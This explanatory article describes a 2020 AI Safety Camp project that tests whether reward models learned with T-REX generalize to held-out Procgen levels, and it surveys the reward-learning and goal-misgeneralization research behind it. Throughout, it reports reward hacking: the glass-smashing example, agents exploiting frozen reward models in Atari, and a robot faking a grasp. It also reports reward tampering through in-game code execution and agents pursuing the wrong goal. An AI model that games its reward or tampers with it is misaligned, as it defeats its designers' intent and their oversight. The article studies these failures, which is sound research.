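# "Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning": the motivation and background of Max Chiswick, Liang Zhou and Anton Makiievskyi's project

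## Why does it matter whether a learned reward generalizes?

Reward learning trains AI systems on an objective learned from human judgments or examples instead of a formula written by a programmer. In *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning* (2020), Anton Makiievskyi, Liang Zhou and Max Chiswick asked whether such an objective still works in situations outside its training data. Many earlier experiments had used Atari games, which repeat the same levels in the same order, so a good score could reflect memory more than skill. The team instead used games whose levels are generated by an algorithm, which let them hold some levels back for testing.

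The three met at AI Safety Camp (AISC), where early-career researchers work together on AI safety projects. AISC counts the 2020 edition as its fourth. The organizers moved it from Toronto to video rooms, and 24 participants in six teams attended from 1 to 10 May. Chiswick later helped organize the fifth edition and died in 2025, according to the memorial post *Max Chiswick (1985–2025)*. AISC's list of outputs credits the three with a blog post, *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning with Procedurally Generated Games*, and links to an installment on the introduction and background. The team's July 2020 draft, on Chiswick's website, covers the whole project in one document, from the motivation to the experiments and next steps, with several summaries still marked "TODO". This account is based on that draft.

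### Rewards that are easy to state, and one that is not

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At every step the agent takes an action, such as a joystick movement, and receives an observation, such as the next video frame, along with a number called the reward, which is computed by a rule called the reward function. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, define as a mapping from all its past actions and observations to a probability for each possible next action. Training changes the policy to increase the average reward, or a sum in which later rewards count for less, but does not check whether the reward function is a good one.

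Whether a learned reward generalizes hardly matters for some tasks, because a designer can write the reward rule in one line and an agent that scores highly has done what the designer wanted. In CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the agent receives +1 for every timestep the pole stays upright. In Blackjack, the reward is whatever the agent wins or loses on each hand.

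Writing a formula for a backflip is harder. The team took this example from Paul Christiano and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which a simulated robot does the flip. Anyone can recognize a backflip, but a formula has to define one in terms of joint angles, heights and speeds, and specify how much to penalize a stumble at the landing.

The formula may also be wrong in a way that its author notices only afterwards. Makiievskyi and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for cleaning up broken glass. The best policy under that rule is to smash as many glass objects as possible, so that there is more to clean up. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score on the stated reward by a route its designer did not intend. A penalty for breakages would close this loophole, but only because someone has already thought of it. A designer can't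 simply forbid unexpected behavior either, because some of it is good. Leike and colleagues give the example of Move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in AlphaGo's favor. Telling a brilliant surprise from a degenerate one requires knowing what the designer wanted, which the formula failed to capture.

### From a written rule to a learned one

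The draft compares the problem to spam filtering. A programmer can list the features of junk mail by hand, and that works to some extent, but a filter that learns from messages people have marked as spam works better. Reward learning applies the same idea to objectives. People supply judgments, for instance by watching two short clips of behavior and picking the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to score behavior in a way that predicts those judgments, and the agent trains on the scores instead of a hand-written reward.

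An older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward function from a demonstration of the task. The team's objection to it is practical: complex tasks are hard to demonstrate. Few people can do a backflip, and fewer still could steer a simulated robot through one. Leike and colleagues add a logical objection. Many reward functions fit the same behavior, including one that pays zero everywhere, since under it every policy is as good as any other. They prefer to rely on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. It does not hold everywhere, they concede. With a yes-or-no question, checking the answer may take as much work as finding it. For backflips it seems safe. (T-REX, the method the team ended up testing, sits somewhere in between: it learns from demonstrations, but they need not be good ones as long as they come with a ranking.)

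### The case for testing the learned reward

According to the notes to the project's code, also titled *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, the team wanted agents that are scalable and aligned, meaning that they act on people's intentions, and an ideal reward-learning algorithm would generalize well. Two years earlier, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind had laid out most of the reasoning that connects this goal to generalization.

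Leike and colleagues split the training of an agent into two problems: learning what to achieve (the reward model) and learning how to achieve it (the policy). In principle, there is always a reward function that captures what the user wants. To construct one, take the set of all histories in which the agent behaves acceptably, and give reward every few steps only if the history so far belongs to that set. As long as the set is not empty, an optimal agent will stay inside it. This proof doesn't help with finding the function in practice, so they also assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data. They don't promise that the research program will succeed.

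Once the agent starts training, the reward model scores its behavior in place of the people whose judgments the model was trained on. An agent may need weeks of play to learn an Atari game, and nobody can grade every move, so people judge a small sample and the model scores the rest. Nearly every score the agent receives is therefore a prediction about behavior that no person has looked at.

Such predictions are dependable only near the training data, because machine-learning models usually give meaningful output only for inputs from the distribution, or mix of situations, they learned from. A change in the kind of situation after training is called a distribution shift, and it can cause crude errors. Leike and colleagues note that modern networks typically use piecewise linear units, which extrapolate in straight lines far from the training data, so the estimated reward tends towards plus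 or minus infinity as inputs become more extreme.

An inaccurate weather forecast at least leaves the weather alone. An agent, by contrast, moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Put the learned reward and the true one on the same scale, and for any run of the agent:

predicted total reward = true total reward + sum of the reward model's errors along the run

Training raises the total reward that the model predicts. It can do that by raising the true total or by leading the agent into situations where the model overestimates the reward, and nothing in the procedure favors the first. So a reward model that is accurate on average over its training data can still be badly wrong about the runs that a well-trained agent produces. A more capable agent is also more likely to find these errors and to pursue the wrong behavior effectively.

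This happened in an Atari experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, which Leike and colleagues reproduce. Ibarz's team froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The reward model's score for the agent kept rising while the agent's real game score collapsed. Even apart from such exploits, the learned rewards in that work varied in quality across nine Atari games. They tracked the true score well in Beamrider, Hero and Q*bert, and poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

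It matters that the reward model is frozen, though, because people who keep supplying judgments while the agent learns can spot an exploit and mark it down. By 2018 researchers had trained agents successfully on learned rewards in gridworlds, Atari games and simulated motor control. Generalization still matters with ongoing feedback, because the feedback arrives after the behavior, which is too late for an email that an assistant should never have sent, and it takes human labor for as long as training lasts. T-REX, the method the team chose, takes its ranked demonstrations once and needs no further queries. The team counted this in its favor, and it does save labor, but it also leaves the reward model permanently frozen, with no one to correct it when the agent strays from the demonstrated behavior.

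Better generalization could help with cases like the broken glass, where the reward function gives a high score to bad behavior. But even an accurate reward model would not prevent reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. Leike and colleagues distinguish the two problems and give an example of tampering from Super Mario World, which lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score.

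Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now used to train language models, has the same arrangement of reward model and agent. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it arose for domains where designing a reward function is hard. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, call RLHF and its variants the dominant approaches to aligning language models with human intent. Some training now combines reward models with automatic verifiers. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, uses a reward model for its human-feedback stage and verifiers for math and code. Researchers are still studying how well reward models generalize, and *RMGAP* (2026) is a benchmark for how well they handle diverse preferences.

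### Two failures that share a name

A learned system generalizes if it works correctly on cases outside its training data. An agent that has only memorized its training levels can perform very well on them but poorly on new ones. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes a maze game in which a sizeable gap between training and test performance remained even after training on 20,000 levels. That result is about policies, but when the reward is also learned, the reward model can fail to generalize too, and "generalization" can refer to either problem.

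In CoinRun, one of the four games the team chose, it is easy to confuse a failure of the reward model with a failure of the policy. The player has to dodge enemies and collect a coin at the end of the level. Suppose that on some new level the coin lies elsewhere, and an agent runs straight past it to the far end. The reward model may have learned to score reaching the end, because the coin was there in all the runs it learned from. Or the reward may be right, and the policy may have learned to run to the end because doing so always earned reward in training.

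A team at the following year's camp showed that a policy can fail this way. As *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* reports, Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau, working with Lauro Langosco, tested a CoinRun agent on levels with the coin in random positions. The agent ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. The team used no reward model, and the game's own reward for getting the coin was correct throughout. In their paper's title, they call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the intended one.

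The two failures look identical from the outside, but one can tell them apart by having the reward model score the run that missed the coin. A high score means the reward model has misjudged the situation, and a low score means the policy is at fault. Leike and colleagues count being able to check this as one advantage of learning the reward separately from the policy. They call the problems that remain when the reward is correct the reward-result gap, which also includes agents that explore too little and training runs that stall early.

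They also consider distribution shift a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy. If a policy fails in a new environment, further training can sometimes repair it as long as the reward model still works, but if the reward model is broken, further training makes the agent better at the wrong task. *Measuring and forecasting risks*, a later research agenda, raises the same concern and highlights the case where a reward model's errors lead to coherent but misdirected behavior.

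The stated goal of Makiievskyi and colleagues was to determine whether existing reward-learning methods generalize well. They planned to compare the learned reward with the game's own score on levels that weren't used to train the reward model. This comparison doesn't involve training a new policy, so problems with that training can't explain a bad result. Their reasons for concern, however, came from research on policies. Agents may have memorized Atari levels, and on Procgen, the OpenAI set of games that includes CoinRun, agents do better on unseen levels when they train on more levels. It was reasonable to guess that reward models would behave similarly, since they are also neural networks that learn from a limited set of levels. The team also tried training new agents on the learned rewards. This is closer to how a reward model would be used in practice, but the results are harder to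 interpret, because an agent might play badly either because the reward is bad or because the agent failed to learn from a good reward.

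## How do the surveyed methods learn a reward from human judgments?

The team's survey covers three reward-learning papers, from 2017, 2018 and 2019, each building on earlier ones. Their methods are meant to avoid the limits of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations.

Many reward functions fit the same behavior, so Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), suggested picking one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse policies. Someone still has to demonstrate the task well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues note that this is hard when the task is to control a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's. Their method only requires people to recognize good behavior.

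### Comparing short clips

The agent starts out acting at random. From then on, three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to raise the total reward that the current reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's behavior, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.
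3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons collected so far.

The clips change as the policy changes, so people keep judging the situations the agent now gets into. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people gave comparisons more consistently.

The reward model outputs a number for every timestep, while the person judges a whole clip. To connect the two, the method adds up the predicted rewards over clip A to get R_A, does the same for clip B, and turns the totals into a probability:

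P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, and chess ratings rest on the same idea: the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training then minimizes a loss, which for each comparison is

loss = −log P(the clip the person chose)

with a tie counting as half a vote for each clip. Suppose the model predicts totals of 3 for A and 2 for B. The probability that the person prefers A is then 0.73. If the person does choose A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chooses B, it is 1.31, and the push on the gap between the two totals is nearly three times as strong, in the opposite direction.

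The prediction depends only on the gap between the two totals, so totals of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Christiano and colleagues shift the rewards so they average zero and fix their spread. They also allow for careless answers by assuming that people respond at random 10% of the time. This changes the 0.73 to 0.71 and, more importantly, keeps every prediction between 0.05 and 0.95, so a single wrong click can't produce a very large loss.

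According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), teaching a simulated robot to backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, with the researchers as judges. Meanwhile, the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which worked but produced a less elegant flip.

On eight standard robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the racing game Enduro, it beat the same algorithm trained on the real score, because the judges gave credit for any progress towards overtaking a car.

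The quality of a reward model is limited by the quality of the human judgments it learns from. In one OpenAI experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* later applied a similar procedure to text. People tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models' summaries drifted to the maximum length.

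Neither example shows whether a reward model works in situations unlike its training data. Christiano and colleagues held back about a third of the comparisons, but these came from the same stream of clips, and they used them to limit overfitting. In a more informative experiment, they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. The policy then moved on to situations that the early clips did not cover, and the results were poor. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The agent's own learning had caused the distribution shift, since the game had not changed. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

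### Adding expert demonstrations

An agent that explores at random may never do anything worth comparing. Teaching by comparison is also slow, since a person conveys only a few hundred bits of information per hour. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues addressed both problems in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) by giving the agent a handful of games played by an expert.

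The agent first learns to imitate the expert, so even its earliest clips show some of the game. The demonstrations then stay in its memory, and training continues to favor the expert's actions in the situations they cover. In some runs, the system also trained the reward model on the demonstrations by pairing clips from the agent's first attempts with clips from the expert and automatically labeling the expert's as better. After that, the loop of clips and comparisons ran much as before, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game, or about nine hours of work at the authors' estimate of 750 an hour.

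With only about 1,000 comparisons, the combination beat pure imitation in seven of nine Atari games. Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q*bert. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro because the expert played rather badly. The reported scores in Enduro and Pong were superhuman, although the expert lost at Pong by an average of eight points.

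In most of these runs, a program rather than a person compared the clips, using their true game scores. This let the researchers run many experiments and check the learned reward. Agents trained on human comparisons did about as well in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The human judges made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, and they did not always prefer what the game rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which don't lower the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. An agent can therefore score low in these games even when the reward model has learned its judges' preferences correctly.

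Ibarz and colleagues compared the learned reward with the true reward using agents that had trained together with the reward model, and the two rewards mostly agreed. They also froze reward models and used them to train new agents from scratch. This was a harder test, because a new agent may reach states that the old one never visited. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than one trained with ongoing feedback, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because it found loopholes in the learned reward.

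The appendices to *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* suggest that the loopholes come from badly timed rewards. The learned reward followed the true one well over 1,000 steps but more coarsely over 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. If a model gives the reward slightly early, as the player approaches a treasure, an agent could collect it repeatedly by walking back and forth. The paper reports no persistent reward hacking when feedback was ongoing.

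Such tests were unusual. McKinney, Duan and colleagues later observed in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that research on reward learning had mainly evaluated agents trained alongside the reward model, which can hide a learned reward's failure to train a new agent. Still, the tests used the frozen models to train a new agent in a familiar game, and nobody tried the models on new levels.

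### Ranking whole runs

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) returned to learning from demonstrations, but without assuming that the demonstrator performs well. If a method looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, the agent inherits the demonstrator's mistakes. The paper's method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best and looks for a reward that explains the ranking, which a reward of zero everywhere can't do. If the reward model identifies what separates a mediocre run from a terrible one, an agent may be able to continue that improvement beyond the best demonstration.

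T-REX uses the same preference formula and loss as Christiano and colleagues, and it needs only the images, not the demonstrator's actions. Twelve demonstrations yield only 66 pairs, so the method cuts them into snippets. For most Atari games it trained on 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long. Nobody judges the snippets themselves. Each inherits the rank of the run it comes from, so some labels are wrong. For example, if one run ends with 600 points and another with 300, a pair may match a scoreless stretch of the better run with a high-scoring stretch of the worse one, and the label will still favor the scoreless stretch. Brown and colleagues accept this noise to get far more training examples.

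In the main Atari experiments, the demonstrations came from partly trained agents and were ranked by their true game scores. T-REX then trained an agent on the learned reward for 50 million frames with no further feedback. The agent beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. The table compares these results with those of Ibarz and colleagues for the seven games that both papers cover. "Combined method" refers to their mix of demonstrations and comparisons.

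| Game | Combined method: best demonstration | Combined method: agent | T-REX: best demonstration | T-REX: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 19,844 | 4,100 | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 79 | 85 | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 803 | 1,200 | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 99,320 | 35,000 | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | 0 | 19 | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 99,450 | 14,000 | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 101,120 | 500 | 600 | 747 |

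In the eighth game, Space Invaders, T-REX scored 1,033, while the best demonstration scored 600. Beating the demonstrator is easier when the demonstrator is weak, and the T-REX figures are for the best of three training runs. The two papers also used different reinforcement-learning algorithms. Even so, T-REX used at most 66 comparisons, though each was between whole games instead of clips lasting under two seconds.

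Human rankings were much noisier. Brown and colleagues paid online workers to compare the same demonstrations, and the majority judgments matched the true order in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games, but it scored almost nothing in Enduro, where the majority judgments were least accurate.

### Progress, or just the passage of time?

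For Atari games, T-REX draws a snippet at random from the worse run, then one of equal length that starts at the same timestep or later in the better run. This rule, which matters for generalization, favors later moments in better runs. Brown and colleagues found that it worked better than choosing both snippets freely. They suggest this is likely because it avoids comparing a late part of a bad run with an early part of a good one, and because it encourages rewards that rise as the player makes progress.

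It also offers the reward model a shortcut. A model that ignored the game and gave more reward the later it was would get every training pair right, except those where both snippets start at the same time. The real model isn't told the time, and the researchers masked the score and the number of lives, but the picture may still reveal how much time has passed. In Breakout, for example, the bricks disappear as the game goes on. The shortcut can work well in a game that always presents the same levels in the same order, because getting further usually means playing better.

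A second design choice favors long games. Before the agent receives a reward, T-REX passes it through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A raw reward of 2 becomes 0.88, and a raw reward of −2 becomes 0.12. Even a bad moment therefore adds to the total, so in a game that ends when the player dies, the agent gets more reward by staying alive, whatever else it does.

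Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick came to suspect something similar. They write in their draft that the T-REX paper gives little indication that its agents learn more than to survive longer, which goes along with higher scores in the games it used. Pong fits that suspicion, since Brown and colleagues report that the reward model there came to favor long games without a clear winner. But other results in the paper don't fit it. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, every demonstration lasted 1,000 steps and T-REX drew its snippet pairs at random, yet from the best set of demonstrations it learned to run about 143 units, while the best demonstration in that set covered 90. In Beam Rider, the frame with the highest predicted reward shows the player destroying an enemy ship and the one with the lowest shows the player losing a life, a contrast that time alone would not produce.

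Of the three papers, this one came closest to testing whether a reward model generalizes. Brown and colleagues plotted predicted against true total reward for runs far better than any demonstration. The predictions held up in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, and were weaker in Pong, Hero and Q*bert. The agent still did very well in Q*bert by finding a repeatable trick that lures an enemy off the edge of the board, so a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate reward model. The plots also test only one kind of novelty, better play in the same game, and don't show what happens on a level with a different layout.

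### Why the team started with T-REX

The team started with the papers by Christiano and Ibarz and found T-REX during the literature review. It was newer and simpler, needed no human in the loop during training, and had produced strong results from 12 demonstrations. The code for both T-REX and Procgen was on GitHub, although the team had to rewrite the core of T-REX to work with Procgen's games.

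The team later questioned whether it should have started with an older, more fundamental method, and wrote in the draft that implementing one of the earlier papers would probably have been worthwhile. But working code for those papers was harder to find, and the team expected that rebuilding the methods would take a lot of time.

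## What can procedurally generated games test, and what do they miss?

Makiievskyi and colleagues pointed out that an agent can memorize Atari's fixed sequence of levels. A reward model trained on Atari runs could take a similar shortcut. If only good players reach the seventh level, the model can assign a high reward to that level's scenery.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, imitated the Atari arrangement to find out how misleading it is. They trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. Every attempt started at level one, clearing a level led to the next, and any failure ended the attempt. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the researchers tested them on levels picked at random, they found that the agents had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution".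 The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fixed order from that of seeing few levels, because agents rarely got past the twentieth level.

Other researchers had tried to make Atari games a better test of generalization by adding randomness to the agent's actions or placing video footage behind the game. Cobbe and colleagues consider these changes superficial because the agent still repeatedly encounters nearly identical states.

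### Separate levels for training and testing

In a procedurally generated game, an algorithm builds each level from a number called a random seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. Researchers can therefore train an agent on some seeds and test it on others. The gap between its scores on the two sets measures overfitting, which means learning details of the training levels that don't carry over to new ones.

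OpenAI built CoinRun for this purpose in 2018. The player starts at the far left of the level, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. The level ends when the player takes the coin, dies by touching an obstacle, or reaches 1,000 steps. The generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences the number and size of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear.

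The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more on an unlimited supply, which came to about two million levels. Each agent trained for 256 million timesteps. They then measured its performance over 10,000 episodes without further learning, and ran the experiment five times. The table shows the percentage of levels completed with two networks, a basic three-layer one that earlier Atari agents had used and a deeper one called IMPALA.

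| Training levels | Basic network: training levels | Basic network: new levels | IMPALA: training levels | IMPALA: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 67 | 99 | 67 |
| 500 | 98 | 71 | 99 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 73 | 98 | 85 |
| 4,000 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 16,000 | 89 | 88 | 98 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 91 | 90 | 98 | 98 |

With only 100 training levels, the deeper network did no better on new levels than the basic one. With 4,000, the deeper network did almost as well on new levels as on the training levels, while the basic network still did 12 points worse on new ones. Completing two-thirds of new levels is also not that impressive. Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent on a later version of CoinRun without letting it see the screen, and it still got about half of the available reward.

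OpenAI also tried regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. On a fixed set of 500 levels, the researchers penalized large weights, randomly switched off parts of the network during training, standardized the signals between layers, and covered parts of the screen with randomly colored rectangles. Each technique improved results on new levels. Combining three of them worked only slightly better than using one, perhaps because they address similar causes of overfitting. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these techniques, but the researchers had little success combining the two approaches. The regularization techniques, though not the random actions, could in principle be applied to a reward model too, since it is also a network that takes the screen as input.

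### Procgen and the team's four games

CoinRun became the first of the 16 games in Procgen. All 16 use the same 15 actions and show the agent a 64-by-64-pixel color image, so the same code can train an agent on any of them. Depending on the game, the generator varies the layout, the artwork and backgrounds, and where and when objects appear. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99% of the levels are solvable.

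To find out how many levels an agent needs to generalize, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels for 200 million timesteps. Agents strongly overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding levels also raised the training score, whereas in supervised learning more data usually lowers it. The researchers attribute this rise to the mix of levels, which they say acts as an implicit curriculum.

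Repeating this experiment for every new algorithm would take too much computation, so they recommend a standard test in which agents train on 500 levels and are scored on unseen ones. They chose 500 because it is near the point where agents begin to generalize. For researchers with less computing power, Procgen has an easy setting with 200 training levels and 25 million timesteps.

Makiievskyi and colleagues played the games themselves and chose four that differ clearly in gameplay and rewards. The last column of the table gives two scores from Cobbe and colleagues for the hard setting: the score an agent gets without seeing the screen, and the approximate maximum score.

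| Game | What the player does | Main rewards | What the generator varies | Unsighted and top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Runs and jumps past saws, enemies and chasms | The coin | Platforms, crates, obstacles | 5 and 10 |
| FruitBot | Steers a robot through gaps in walls | Gains for fruit, larger losses for other objects, a bonus at the end | Walls, gaps, gates, objects | −0.5 and 27.2 |
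| StarPilot | Flies a ship and dodges enemy fire | Shooting enemies | Type and timing of enemies and obstacles | 1.5 and 35 |
| BigFish | Eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones | Each fish eaten, and a large reward for becoming the biggest | Timing and position of fish | 0 and 40 |

These differences matter for T-REX. A CoinRun run earns either the full reward or nothing, so successful runs can't be ranked by score. FruitBot is the only one of the four games in which a player can lose points, and on average half of its objects are harmful. The games also differ in how well survival time predicts the score. In BigFish, a player that lives longer has more time to eat, but in CoinRun taking the coin ends the level, so a good run can be short.

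### What the new levels have in common

New levels only test an agent on what the generator varies. CoinRun's generator changes the platforms and obstacles but always puts the coin at the end, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward on every level, including new ones. The IMPALA agent trained on unlimited levels completed 98% of new ones, but it could have done so by pursuing either goal, and testing it on more levels from the same generator wouldn't show which.

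Other generators don't have this problem. OpenAI's 2018 study included a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, that scatters several coins at random across each level, so an agent that just ran to the end would miss some.

A year later, an AI Safety Camp team studied this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The team trained its agents on the standard game, typically using 100,000 levels, ten times as many as Procgen agents had needed to close the gap. Even so, the agents generally ran past a coin that had been moved, although they still dodged obstacles competently.

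As a baseline, the researchers calculated how often a player who couldn't see the coin would pick it up by accident. The trained agents picked it up more often than that, so they did not ignore it completely. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it, and increasing that share helped further.

Agents needed more variety in a maze game. The agent, a mouse trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner, went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese at random spots in a region around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until that region was quite large. One likely reason is that heading for the corner is still nearly right when the cheese is close to it.

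In another maze, the reward during training was a yellow line. When the agent was later offered a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The training data didn't determine whether color or shape mattered, so the agent's choice reflects a bias of the network or the training algorithm.

### Would a learned reward make the same mistake?

Langosco and colleagues used no reward model, so their result doesn't show that one would learn to reward the end of the level instead of the coin. Their study does include related evidence from the critic, a second network in their training algorithm that estimates from the screen how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. A network trained to predict reward from images had therefore learned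 to rely on the wrong feature. However, a critic predicts future reward, and being near the end is good evidence of that in ordinary levels, whereas a reward model should score what is happening now.

The policy also did not simply follow the critic. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall where the coin usually lies, but when the researchers made this wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. Langosco and colleagues warn that such a mismatch could lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal even if its critic were correct.

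Lee Sharkey, who ran the critic experiments, also worked with Chiswick, Daniel Braun and Joe Kwon at the same camp on a project to work out what happens inside a CoinRun agent's network. Chiswick also helped Langosco's team adapt their training code.

When a reward is learned from demonstrations, the demonstrations can already leave it unclear whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level, because every player who gets the coin on an ordinary CoinRun level also reaches the end.

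Levels with moved coins would help a reward model only if they were among the demonstrations. If they were added only when the agent trains, a frozen reward model that had learned to reward reaching the end would keep doing so. It is also unclear whether 2% would be enough, because Langosco's agents received the exact reward on those levels, whereas T-REX has only rankings of whole runs and mislabels some of its snippets.

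This also limits what Makiievskyi and colleagues could learn by comparing the learned reward with the true one on held-out levels. On standard CoinRun levels, a reward model that had learned to reward reaching the end would have passed this test.

### How much variety is enough?

The 2% figure doesn't carry over to every game. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training can neglect rare levels. Suppose that scores range from 0 to 1, and that the intended goal and a substitute, such as reaching the end, call for different behavior in only a small share of the training levels. A policy that pursues the substitute perfectly loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each of these, so

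loss in average score ≤ share of levels that separate the two goals

If the share is 1%, ignoring the intended goal lowers the average by at most 0.01. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, the policy may have the wrong goal.

Their alternative is to train for the worst case, using a quantity called regret:

regret = best achievable score on a level − the policy's score on it

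An adversary, here a program that selects training levels, looks for levels where the policy's regret is highest. If a mouse always runs to the corner, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary selects more of these until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's highest regret is within some small distance of the minimum possible, its score will be within the same distance of the best achievable on any mix of the game's levels. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level, and a slightly modified version covers cases where it can't.

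They tested this in three maze games similar to those of Langosco and colleagues. Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be separating levels in two games and 1% in the third. When the cheese was usually in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The most advanced version worked in every game with as little as one separating level in 100,000, but it used the exact best possible score for each level, which is usually unknown. With estimated scores, the same method did worse than ordinary training in a game about collecting keys to open chests. An adversary also can't select levels that never come up, unless it can create them by editing others.

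The main obstacle for reward learning is another assumption, that the reward is reliable on the rare levels. If a reward model gives full reward for reaching the end, a policy that runs to the end has no regret under that model, so the adversary won't find anything to correct.

The length of training matters as well. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a maze agent that trained with the cheese in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and at a random location in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the corner region, passing through the cheese where possible, and finally it went directly to the cheese. An agent whose training stops too early may therefore have the wrong goal, even if most of its training levels distinguish that goal from the intended one.

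A possible drawback of more varied training is that it makes reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* supports this hypothesis with a toy model in which sufficiently diverse training can make reasoning about reward dominant, even if it is very rare at the start. Working out what earns reward is useful in any game, whereas running to the right helps only in games like CoinRun.

An agent that reasons this way would probably be less likely to mistake the end of the level for the coin. But if its reward came from a reward model, it would also have more reason to look for situations where the model's reward is too high.

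Most arguments about which traits training favors are still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common, so researchers can compare and test these arguments.

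## What did the team ask, and what did its first experiments show?

In their draft, Makiievskyi and colleagues mainly ask whether existing reward-learning methods generalize well. Testing T-REX on Procgen also led them to ask how the number of demonstrations affects the reward model and how to score a learned reward against the true one.

The team expected reward models to improve with more demonstrations, because more varied play should help the models pick up small differences. They thought models trained on only a few demonstrations would probably overfit.

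### From trained agents to a learned reward

The experiments had four steps:

1. Train an agent on the game's true reward with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and save copies of it throughout training.
2. Have the saved copies play, and record their runs as demonstrations.
3. Train a reward model on some of these demonstrations with T-REX, and test it on other levels.
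4. Train a new agent with PPO on the learned reward instead of the game's own.

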